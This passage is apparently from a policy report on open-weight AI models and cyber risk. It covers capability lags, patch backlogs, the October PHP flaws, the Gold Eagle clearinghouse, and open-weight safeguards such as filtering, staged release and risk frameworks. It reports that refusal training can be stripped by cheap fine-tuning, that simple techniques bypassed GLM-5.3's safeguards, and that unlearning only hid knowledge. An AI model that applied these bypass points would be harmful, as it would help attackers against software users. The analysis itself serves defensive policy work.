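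The estimated lag also depends on which closed model it is counted from. AISI used Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June and described as only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview, which appeared in April, would have done about as well on the new ranges, K3.1 Pro's lag was more than six months. Moonshot published the model's weights in November, some weeks after launching it, so defenders with early access to Mythos Preview may have had about seven months before anyone could download an equally capable model.

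The tests make open models look further behind than they are. AISI did not use special tools or further training to improve the models' performance, and it thinks its July results slightly understate what they can do. Anyone with the weights can add such tools and training, and can keep doing so for months after release.

The lag also looks shorter than it is because testers count from a model's public release or limited launch, when a closed developer may already have been using it internally for months. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July included one that OpenAI had not released.

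An attacker who gets past a closed model's safeguards, or buys illegally resold access, can use the capability without waiting for an open model to match it. For an attacker who can do neither, test scores understate how much an open release helps. Testers compare the open model with a closed one whose safeguards are off, but the public version of that closed model would have refused much of the work.

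In December, AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same since July. But a steady lag in months can mean a growing difference in ability when the closed models improve faster. According to AISI, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved "Zero Energy" in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never solved it. K3.1 Pro can't solve it either. AISI expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models during 2027.

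## Whether a head start gets systems patched in time

A flaw stays dangerous until users install a fix, no matter how long attackers have to wait for a comparable model. By early November 2026, the month Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. AI models had made finding flaws fast and cheap, but people still had to check each flaw, write a patch and get it onto affected machines.

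### From a suspected flaw to an installed patch

A model that scans code flags suspected flaws. Someone has to reproduce each one, decide whether it is real and judge how serious it is. Anthropic uses six outside security firms to do this for the flaws its models find in open-source software. The finder then reports a confirmed flaw privately to the maintainer, who writes a patch. Operators often test the patch before installing it to make sure it doesn't break anything.

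By convention, finders publish the details of a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes first. The delay gives users time to update, but AI has made it less protective. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports developer Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. Open-source projects are especially exposed because their fixes often appear in public code before users receive them. GLM-5.3 built its Firefox exploits from such fixes.

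Checking vulnerability reports takes up much of a maintainer's time. Stenberg (2026), the lead developer of curl, says in his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that the project now receives many good reports. Each takes hours or days to assess, and the better ones take longer. Many describe real bugs that are not vulnerabilities, and some are duplicates because several people run the same tools. The reports rarely include a fix, but fixing a flaw is usually quick once the maintainers have confirmed it.

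### Glasswing's figures at each stage

On 22 May, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. It did not say how many of these the partners had patched, or how many patches users had installed. Some partners worked fast. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

Anthropic does publish figures for its separate scan of open-source software. The table combines its May report with the Anthropic (2026) disclosure dashboard from November. The May column covers only flaws rated high or critical, so the difference between the columns does not measure growth.

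| Stage | High or critical severity, 22 May | All severities, 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Found by a model | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed | 1,094 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | Not given | 3,635 |
| Patched | 75 | 629 |
| Installed by users | Not given | Not given |

Of the 5,087 flaws reported by November, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without an outside firm checking them, sometimes at the maintainers' request. The other 1,862 came through the firms, which had confirmed 6,009 findings. The remaining confirmed findings include bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. But Anthropic also acknowledges that it has yet to report many real flaws because it lacks the capacity to process them.

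*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that by May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws of all severities, or 6%. By November the share was 12%. Anthropic had explained the low May figure partly by noting that most of the 90-day windows were still open. That explanation no longer works for the flaws reported by May. Even if all 629 patches made by November were for those flaws, about 60% of the flaws were still unpatched more than five months later.

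The true share of flaws patched could be somewhat higher, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and Anthropic may miss those patches. *About this dashboard* (2026) says that Anthropic later removed many duplicates from its totals, so the May group may have contained fewer distinct flaws. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That is hard to reconcile with the backlog, unless the average covers only flaws already patched.

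A security vendor's audit, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), found other problems with the figures. The dashboard then listed 421 patched flaws, while Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings listed 202. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers have rated only some of the findings, but the gap suggests that the headline counts of serious flaws are too high. In 18 cases, maintainers had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

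Anthropic counts the patches that were released but doesn't report how many of them users installed, and it warns that a released patch may not have spread widely. Companies that fix their own code can move faster because they don't have to wait for a volunteer to do it. Customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using the weaker Claude Opus 4.7.

### The October 2026 disclosures

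On 21 October, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released an urgent fix for two critical flaws. An attacker could use them to take over a server, according to ABC News' *Urgent security fix issued for code vital to estimated 70%* (2026). Two security companies, Calif and Wiz, had found the flaws separately with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon.

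*Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) reports that a security audit had already found one of the flaws in 2024, but the PHP Foundation had more pressing problems, its developers could not agree on a fix, and nobody had worked out how to exploit it. PHP has one full-time employee, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*, and these priorities were reasonable for a small project when writing an exploit took rare skill. Other projects have probably set aside similar flaws because an attack seemed impractical, and a capable model can now test that assumption with little effort.

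The secrecy before the release also failed. After details leaked, PHP published the patch on 21 October, a day earlier than planned. The foundation blamed Calif for leaking a video of the exploit and the software company Chainguard for publishing fixes six hours early. But *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports attempts before these leaks, on 17 October, and mass activity soon after the patch. Two teams had already found the flaws independently, so the attackers may have done so too, though an earlier leak is also possible.

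InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that once the patch was out, operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had installed. Many servers were running outdated versions, and some large sites went offline as a precaution.

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, concluded that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. Some critics thought the danger had been overstated because AI-written exploits often depend on unrealistic assumptions about the target. PHP also had the whole industry's attention that week, which a flaw in an obscure library would not get. In the same few days, developers had to deal with flaws in GitLab, the musl system library and the AI tool LiteLLM, and someone posted Linux vulnerabilities in the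 wrong group chat.

The disclosures added to an already heavy year. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been publicly disclosed in 2026 by 13 November, over twice the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in one monthly release in July. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, moved to a two-week update cycle. But rushed patches may themselves break systems, a suspicion raised by outages in November at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration.

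*The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of AI-discovered vulnerabilities let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, so maintainers cannot safely ignore the extra reports. The surge in reports may not last. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, saw signs in November that it had peaked. A project has a finite number of old flaws, and developers can now use the same models to check new code before releasing it. But stronger models may still find flaws that the current ones miss.

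### Calculating the margin

The margin is the time left between the point at which users have installed a fix and the point at which attackers can freely use a comparable model:

Margin = lag − (government review + discovery + disclosure and repair + installation)

Suppose open-weight models lag by five months. The government reviews the model for one month before the trusted partners get it. A partner finds a flaw on its first day, disclosure and repair take three months, and installation takes two. The margin is 5 − (1 + 0 + 3 + 2), or minus one month, so attackers would have a comparable model for a month before users finished installing the fix.

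| Change to the example | Margin |
|---|---|
| No change | −1 month |
| No government review | 0 |
| Installation takes one month instead of two | 0 |
| Disclosure and repair take half as long | +0.5 months |
| The partner finds the flaw two months after getting access | −3 months |
| The lag is four months, the low end of AISI's July estimate | −2 months |
| The lag is seven months, the high end | +1 month |

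A month saved at any stage improves the margin by a month. Disclosure and repair take longest, so they offer the most room for improvement. Dropping the government review would only bring the margin to zero, but if maintainers could check and patch a flaw within a month, the margin would rise to plus one month even with the review. Anthropic appears to have reached a similar view. In June, it planned to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them, and getting the patches installed. Many of its partners were already using Mythos Preview to write patches.

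However, installation matters more than its two months suggest, because a published patch can reveal the flaw even to someone with a weaker model. Those months are therefore dangerous even when the margin is positive. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) notes that attackers can now use AI to write exploits for newly discovered flaws within minutes. It cites a March estimate by the security company Mandiant that patches arrived seven days after exploits on average.

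Mythos Preview's partners had more favourable conditions than the example assumes. No formal government review delayed them, and they had about seven months before anyone could download a comparable model. If repair took three months and installation two, a flaw found at the start would have been patched about two months before that model's release. But three months was far too optimistic for many open-source flaws, as the unpatched reports from May show.

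The calculation assumes a single length for each stage, but a careful bank may install a patch in days while a neglected server never gets it. The margin for the same flaw can therefore be positive for one operator and negative for another. Defenders may also keep some advantage after the lag ends, because by then they may have an even stronger closed model.

### The first developer to release

Attackers need only one developer to publish a comparable model. Suppose *k* outside developers are working independently, and each takes 12 months on average to release one. If the times follow an exponential distribution, the chance that a particular developer has not released after *t* months is e^(−*t*/12). The chance that none of them has is e^(−*kt*/12), so the first release takes 12/*k* months on average.

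| Outside developers | Average wait for the first release | Chance that none has released after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 61% |
| 2 | 6 months | 37% |
| 3 | 4 months | 22% |
| 4 | 3 months | 14% |
| 6 | 2 months | 5% |

In the example above, review, repair and installation take six months. With four outside developers, defenders would have that long only about one time in seven. Persuading one of the four to hold back would extend the average wait from three months to four. If there were only two developers, persuading one would extend it from six months to 12. An agreement may therefore gain little time until it covers nearly all developers.

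Developers' release dates are correlated, because several developers may be waiting for the same chips, copying the same closed model or following the same government's policy. If each still averages 12 months, the first release comes later than the formula for independent developers predicts. If they all release together, the average wait is 12 months however many there are. If half of each developer's chance of releasing in any month comes from an event that leads them all to release at once, the average wait with four developers is 4.8 months instead of three.

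Correlation also has a drawback for defenders, because several models may appear at once. Nor does it protect against events that speed up every developer, such as a published training method or a stolen model, which could shorten the 12-month average itself. Competition for scarce chips could have the opposite effect on timing from correlation, bringing the first release sooner than 12/*k* months, because one developer's delay could help another finish early.

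The exponential distribution is convenient but crude. It makes a release just as likely in the first month as in any later one, but a developer that has only begun training needs time to finish. The average is also little help in predicting which developer will be first.

### A model of who gets delayed

Withholding an AI model delays defenders as well as attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares these effects mathematically. In its analysis, a developer can keep access restricted, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publish immediately with safeguards, or publish immediately with few restrictions. The paper assumes that sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders look for a substitute while the developer withholds its model, whereas opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is freely available.

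Each group's time to find a substitute follows an exponential distribution. Attackers have several independent routes to a substitute, and each adds to the rate at which they find one. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, restriction gives attackers more time with the capability than it gives defenders.

In Commey's baseline example, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to get a substitute for the restricted model, and defenders take about 1.43. After a year of restriction, 39% of these attackers and 50% of defenders would still have no substitute. If the model is equally useful to both groups, releasing it then would help defenders more than sophisticated attackers. But it would also give almost the full benefit to opportunistic attackers, who would otherwise have had little chance of getting a substitute. Release is therefore not justified just because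 sophisticated attackers get substitutes faster than defenders.

For a head start to work, selected defenders must deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. Commey gives the probability as

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. If defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months, a one-year head start works only 11% of the time. Making it longer barely helps. If repair and installation instead average five months, and attackers can use a release from any of four independent developers averaging 12 months each, the chance is at most 38%.

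Commey also ran the full model with 2,048 combinations of inputs. Immediate release with safeguards gave the best result in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, restricted access in 18.3%, and release with few restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend heavily on the input ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. Restricted access, for example, was best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones.

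The inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured how quickly attackers find substitutes or how quickly defenders turn access into protection. Commey also leaves out common shocks and assumes that a group either has an adequate substitute or does not, though a model might be good at finding flaws and poor at exploiting them.

A more serious weakness for software security is that the model omits the queue for repairs. In the model, wider participation makes defence more productive because more people can cover more kinds of software. Curl's experience suggests that extra participants may send duplicate reports that a few maintainers have to assess. These participants would help more by testing or installing patches. The formula for the head start is still useful because it shows that defenders' speed matters as well as the length of the delay.

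### Defenders who cannot use the access

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's security team tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's recorded actions. According to Commey, the models refused because the requests contained real attack commands and exploits. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own computers. In this case, safeguards meant to favour defenders hindered them, though Hugging Face did not name the models that refused and nobody has measured how often this happens.

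Vetted access should reduce such refusals for organisations that have applied in advance. Anthropic's two-day target for its lowest tier, though quick for an application, is slow for a company in the middle of an attack. Running an open model instead is also difficult. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, which most small organisations do not have.

Other defenders can use a model but cannot act on its findings. In May, some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write patches. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the bugs that Mythos had found, but a town's water utility could not do the same. Some industrial systems are custom-built and difficult to patch, so their operators have to reduce the risk in other ways. The June order singles out small hospitals, banks and utilities for better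 tools, but these organisations often have the fewest people to use them.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The same order created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws, check the findings, and help prioritise and distribute patches. The White House (2026) launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026) lists the treasury and defence secretaries and the heads of the NSA and CISA among the officials involved. Companies take part voluntarily.

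Reports enter through VINCE, Carnegie Mellon University's existing platform, where software is supposed to analyse and prioritise them before human coordinators contact maintainers. The law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that Gold Eagle adds to existing disclosure programmes rather than replacing them. Gold Eagle was not open to the public in August, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* (2026).

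A clearinghouse could speed up several stages of patching. If it removed duplicate reports and false alarms before they reached maintainers, it would save the hours that Stenberg describes. It could also help with installation, the stage with the least evidence of progress. Dan Lorenc, the chief executive of Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that government has an important role in telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it. The government also knows which systems foreign hackers are targeting, so it could tell a power company, for example, which patch to install first.

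It is doubtful that Gold Eagle has enough staff for this. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, warned that the university's coordination centre lacked the funding for enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Such delays would lengthen the stage that the clearinghouse was meant to shorten. Most researchers will also probably keep reporting directly to maintainers, which would limit how many duplicates Gold Eagle can catch.

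Collecting unpatched flaws in one database creates another danger, because an intruder would get all of them at once. Critics also question why the Treasury has a leading role. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, but researchers and software makers have much longer relationships with CISA and the university's centre. Alex Stamos, security chief at the software firm Corridor, would rather restore CISA's staff and partnerships, which the administration had cut. Industry has also started its own coordination projects, including Akrites at the Linux Foundation and Athena at Chainguard. Nobody has explained how these will divide the work with Gold Eagle.

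The White House's launch announcement gave no figures for the number of flaws patched or the time repairs took. Moussouris urged officials to record a baseline early, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the clearinghouse had helped.

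## What open-weight developers can do before and after release

Patching takes months, so defenders would benefit from anything that delays or weakens the models attackers can download. The US review framework exempts open-weight models, so their developers decide whether to do either. Most of the safeguards that closed developers rely on stop working once the weights are public, so open-weight developers have to do most of their safety work before release.

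### Which safeguards survive a download

When a copy of a model runs on someone else's computer, the developer cannot screen requests, monitor use or close accounts. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that Z.ai can protect its own hosted service, but an attacker can avoid those protections by running the model elsewhere.

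Refusal training and gaps in what the model has learned both stay in the weights. A user can remove refusals with a little further training, but filling a gap means teaching the model something new. Some developers also publish separate programs, such as Mistral's Shieldstral, that screen requests and answers. Anyone running the model can switch these off. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), these programs still help prevent accidental misuse and give companies that build on the model a starting point for their own protections.

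Making safeguards difficult to remove offers limited protection, because a professional team can strip them from a model and publish the result for people who lack the skill to do this themselves. The largest models are expensive to run and retrain, though, so Tse and colleagues think most of the risk from these models comes from well-resourced groups.

### Removing attack material from training data

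A developer can find and remove training data that teaches a dangerous skill. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences. In the studies they cite, models trained on filtered data from the start resisted hostile retraining far better than models whose developers tried to fix the problem afterwards, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

It is less clear that filtering works for hacking than for chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, where the American developer Thinking Machines cites promising results. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that much of biology depends on specific findings that a model learns from particular documents, such as which reagents and conditions work. Hacking depends much more on general programming skill, which developers want to keep. A capable model might also work out what the filter removed, and a user can supply missing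 information in a prompt or let the model look it up.

Z.ai's experience shows how hard it is to separate these skills. The company built GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, including on finding vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's ability to write exploits grew more than Z.ai had intended. Its score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, calls this capability "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected.

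### What filtering did to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has published an unusually direct comparison of a model with and without filtering. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training, including practice at tasks in hundreds of fields. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, summarises the company's account that the model steadily got better at finding and exploiting flaws as training increased. Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks among the practice exercises, so it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

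Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its choosing with the software's defences on. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for Kimi K3, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

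Filtering therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. It doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker who fails with one flaw can often try another. The effect may have been small partly because Moonshot filtered late. K3.1 Pro inherited whatever K3 had already learned, whereas the more encouraging studies filtered the data from the start.

Moonshot has not published the test, so outsiders cannot judge how hard the tasks are. They also cannot tell whether the filter reduced exploit skill in general or mainly removed material that resembled the test. They can measure the released version, but they do not have the unfiltered one to compare it with. Moonshot may not want working exploits to leak, but it could have let a body such as AISI run the test on both versions.

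The test may also have had too few tasks to show whether filtering made a difference. Moonshot also recorded a score of 85.7% for DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash. All four scores are consistent with a test of 21 tasks, with 19, 17, 7 and 18 solved, but they fit a test of 42 or 63 tasks equally well. If there were only 21, filtering changed the result by two tasks, which could easily be chance.

Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", AsiaOne reports. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The capability this aim permits rises whenever closed models improve. An open model behind the frontier can also give attackers something new, because developers of closed models block much of the same work. Moonshot's principle allows models as capable as K3.1 Pro, which AISI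 later found to be about as capable as Mythos 5 on three cyber ranges.

A stricter rule would compare a new model with the open models that attackers already have. K3.1 Pro might pass that test too, because V4.1-Flash scored higher in Moonshot's own figures. But if each developer can justify a release by comparing it with the previous one, open models can become far more dangerous without any single release adding much. Tse and colleagues recommend reviewing this cumulative change as well as each model.

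### Refusals and resistance to retraining

Open-weight developers have applied refusal training unevenly. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 safeguards meant to reject malicious requests, but simple techniques bypassed them in most of the simulated tests that Anthropic published.

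A model that refuses reliably may stop refusing after fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). Tse and colleagues report that users can accidentally weaken refusals by fine-tuning a model on harmless data.

Closed models share this weakness if their developers let customers fine-tune them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. OpenAI could at least monitor and restrict that service. Thinking Machines concludes that refusals are not a durable safeguard for open-weight models. They may still stop people who use the model as supplied, and they hinder defenders less than refusals in a closed model do, because defenders can remove them too.

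Researchers have tried to make safeguards resist retraining, ideally so well that removing them would take almost as much work as training a new model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarized by Tse and colleagues, calls this work promising but says robust protection has been hard to achieve. Some "unlearning" methods, which try to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, only hid it, and a little unrelated training brought it back. The tests used to judge these methods can also make them look more durable than they are.

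A newer approach puts selected skills in a separate part of the model during training, so the developer can leave that part out of the public release. If this worked for hacking skills, vetted defenders could use the full model while everyone else got the reduced one. Researchers have shown the method only in small models, and the overlap between hacking and programming would remain a problem.

### Testing after hostile fine-tuning

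Because users can remove refusals, a developer needs to know what its model can do without them. Before releasing the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines fine-tuned both to comply with harmful requests and tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological and nuclear tasks. The altered versions performed about as well as existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release, and one of them, FAR.AI, covered hacking.

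This is useful evidence about Inkling, which is not among the most capable models. But the fine-tuning made the models more willing to help attackers, and a well-funded attacker could also train a model to be better at hacking. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open model by the most dangerous version a well-resourced group could make. They cite research in which OpenAI estimated how dangerous such a version could be by adapting open-weight models for hacking and biological misuse.

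Testing a model's hacking ability before release protects people only if the developer is prepared to delay or cancel the release after a bad result. Testing can also miss abilities that appear later, when users combine the model with better tools.

### Staged release through a hosted service

A developer can first offer a model through its own service and publish the weights later. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. On 14 August it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled settings and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws.

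eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* adds that only vetted partners could use the most sensitive exploit features. It also quotes Gabriel Wagner of the safety organisation Concordia AI, who believed that no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights. Alongside the announcement, Z.ai published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects.

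Z.ai released the weights on 28 August. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the licence requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service. It therefore restricts the companies most likely to obey a licence, while criminals can ignore it. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after release. The two weeks before release gave Z.ai time to run tests, but few maintainers could have fixed a newly found flaw and got the patch installed in that time.

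Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on its own service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. The 12 days between were long enough for a first outside assessment, since UK AISI and CAISI had tested Kimi K3 a week after its launch, before its weights were public. But AISI published its results for K3.1 Pro on 8 December, more than a month after Moonshot released the weights.

Moonshot could also have given trusted testers supervised access to the weights so they could try hostile fine-tuning. It could have scanned widely used open-source code, sent the findings to maintainers, and studied what people on its own service tried to do. Repairs would have been harder to fit in because the launch came two days after the urgent PHP fix, when many maintainers and operators were already busy.

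But Moonshot announced the deadline for releasing the weights along with the model, which suggests that it did not expect the 12 days to change its decision. Under Thinking Machines' proposal, a limited group of defenders gets the model first, then the public gets monitored access, and the developer opens access further only if the evidence supports it, so a staged release may end without published weights. Thinking Machines has not yet said what evidence would be enough or what would make it stop.

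Its proposal also includes an intermediate stage, in which customers fine-tune a model that stays on the developer's computers. Customers can adapt the model to their own work, while the developer can still monitor them and revoke access. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. This arrangement would suit a security team that wants a specialised model, but not one that must keep its data on its own premises.

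### Withholding the weights

A developer that withholds the weights keeps all the controls that a hosted service allows. It can still publish the weights later, once defenders are better prepared, but it cannot take them back after publishing. However, withholding them removes the main reason some users chose an open model.

How much time this gains depends on the other developers. In the earlier example with four independent developers, persuading one to hold back gained only a month on average. A company that expects a competitor to publish soon may therefore see little benefit in waiting, and if all four think this way, none of them waits.

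### What a developer can still do afterwards

After release, a developer can watch its hosted service for patterns of abuse, which may hint at how people use downloaded copies. It can also build identifying marks into the weights to help investigators trace a modified copy to the original, although a determined user can remove the marks. Tse and colleagues see sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, as the natural place for identity checks and monitoring once the developer has lost control of the model. But the original use restrictions often disappear when someone modifies a model and uploads it again.

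None of these measures can recall a model after its release. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 has shown 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions, which need less memory to run. The number of users is probably much lower, because one person can download a model many times, but removing the original page would still leave plenty of copies for people to share.

### Frameworks for deciding what to publish

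Concordia AI and Z.ai published their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* in November 2026. It covers every stage from planning to after release, and asks developers to consider together where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how well society could withstand the harm. An open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because anyone can get it and nobody can monitor every copy. The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

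| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from maliciously modified versions | Publishes the weights with documentation and follows reports of their effects |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further protections | Restricts access or releases the model in stages |
| Red | Risk is unacceptable | Suspends or postpones release |

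The green zone is a demanding standard because the developer has to consider what the model could do after others modify it. But the framework is voluntary and relies heavily on the developer's judgment. Its red lines for hacking come from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after release, the developer can no longer withdraw the weights, so the framework leaves everyone else to deal with the problem.

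Z.ai also helped write rules that apply to its own products. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but don't say which zone it belonged in. A yellow rating would explain why the release was staged, but not why the stages ended after two weeks. A green rating would be hard to reconcile with the Firefox exploits researchers later built with the model. The framework came out almost three months after GLM-5.3 was released, so Z.ai's next powerful model will be a fairer test of the framework.

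*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposed tiers of release based on demonstrated safety. A developer would publish weights only if it had credible evidence that it could manage the risks. Independent testers and standard-setters would help define the thresholds, and governments would regulate use and strengthen defences. Özcan and colleagues warned that one company could publish a model that another considered too dangerous, and that outsiders could not check whether either had followed its own policy.

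Moonshot's evidence would not meet their standard, because it showed that K3.1 Pro was somewhat weaker than it might have been, but not that its remaining ability was safe to publish. The Centre for Future Generations, the institute behind *Beyond the Binary*, suggests in *Can open weight models ever be safe* that developers might eventually give some weights only to verified users. Those users could still host the model privately, but a single leaked copy could make it available to everyone.

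### The case for open release

Some defensive work needs a model the defender controls. A bank may be unable to send its source code or records of an attack to another company, and some industrial sites have no reliable internet connection. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer changes the terms or a government orders the service to shut down, as happened with Fable 5 in June. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 when commercial models refused to help with its investigation. Moonshot makes a similar argument about old software that rarely gets a security review.

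Researchers also need access to weights to study how a model works internally. Thinking Machines notes that researchers learned how shallow refusal training is by examining open models. Defenders can also adapt open models. The team that won the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition, fine-tuned a model to find and fix vulnerabilities.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. The evidence on patching supports his point about speed, but it doesn't show that hospitals would be safer without open models, since they might have the same unpatched machines and fewer tools for investigating an attack.

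Gomes argues that restricting open models moves their use to places where nobody can monitor it, because people who lose access may turn to unofficial copies, foreign providers or smuggled chips. He cites a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. He also cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips.

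These examples show that people evade restrictions on things that already exist. The argument is therefore stronger against banning public models than against withholding new ones, which have no copies to pass around. A downloaded model is also harder to monitor than a hosted one, so publishing the weights hides some use too. Gomes does not defend unconditional openness either, and wants safeguards built into the chips that run the models.

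A developer can correct a mistaken delay more easily than a mistaken release. It can publish a safe model later, but once it has published a dangerous one, it can only help others cope with the consequences. This is a good reason to ask for more evidence before a release. Delay can still do harm, however, because defenders lose time and may miss flaws that the model would have found.

### Nathan Lambert's second look

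Events in October led Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and prominent defender of open models, to re-examine his position. A few weeks earlier, he had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected more attacks, but not a sudden change in risk. His main evidence was GLM-5.3, which he thought matched Mythos Preview's ability. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he saw little public sign that much had changed.

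Lambert (2026) returned to his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* on 30 October, after the PHP and GitLab disclosures. He largely stood by the argument but admitted that he was nervous about it and was not a security expert. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry maintains software. He also gave more credit to safety researchers who had described the danger in measured terms. He still thought that serious harm required several things to go right for the attacker. The Firefox exploit, for instance, works only if the victim visits a page the attacker has prepared.

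The October disclosures provide little evidence about open weights in particular, because researchers found the PHP flaws with the help of closed models. The quiet month Lambert noted after GLM-5.3's release is also weak evidence, since attackers need time to build a new model into their operations and victims may take months to notice or report an intrusion. Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 against treating the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety.

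By late November, Britain's NCSC was reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, which it linked partly to cheap open models. This fits Lambert's prediction that attacks would accelerate without a collapse, but it suggests that open models are already helping attackers. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights had by then been public for only about three weeks.

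## Smaller developers and the reach of binding law

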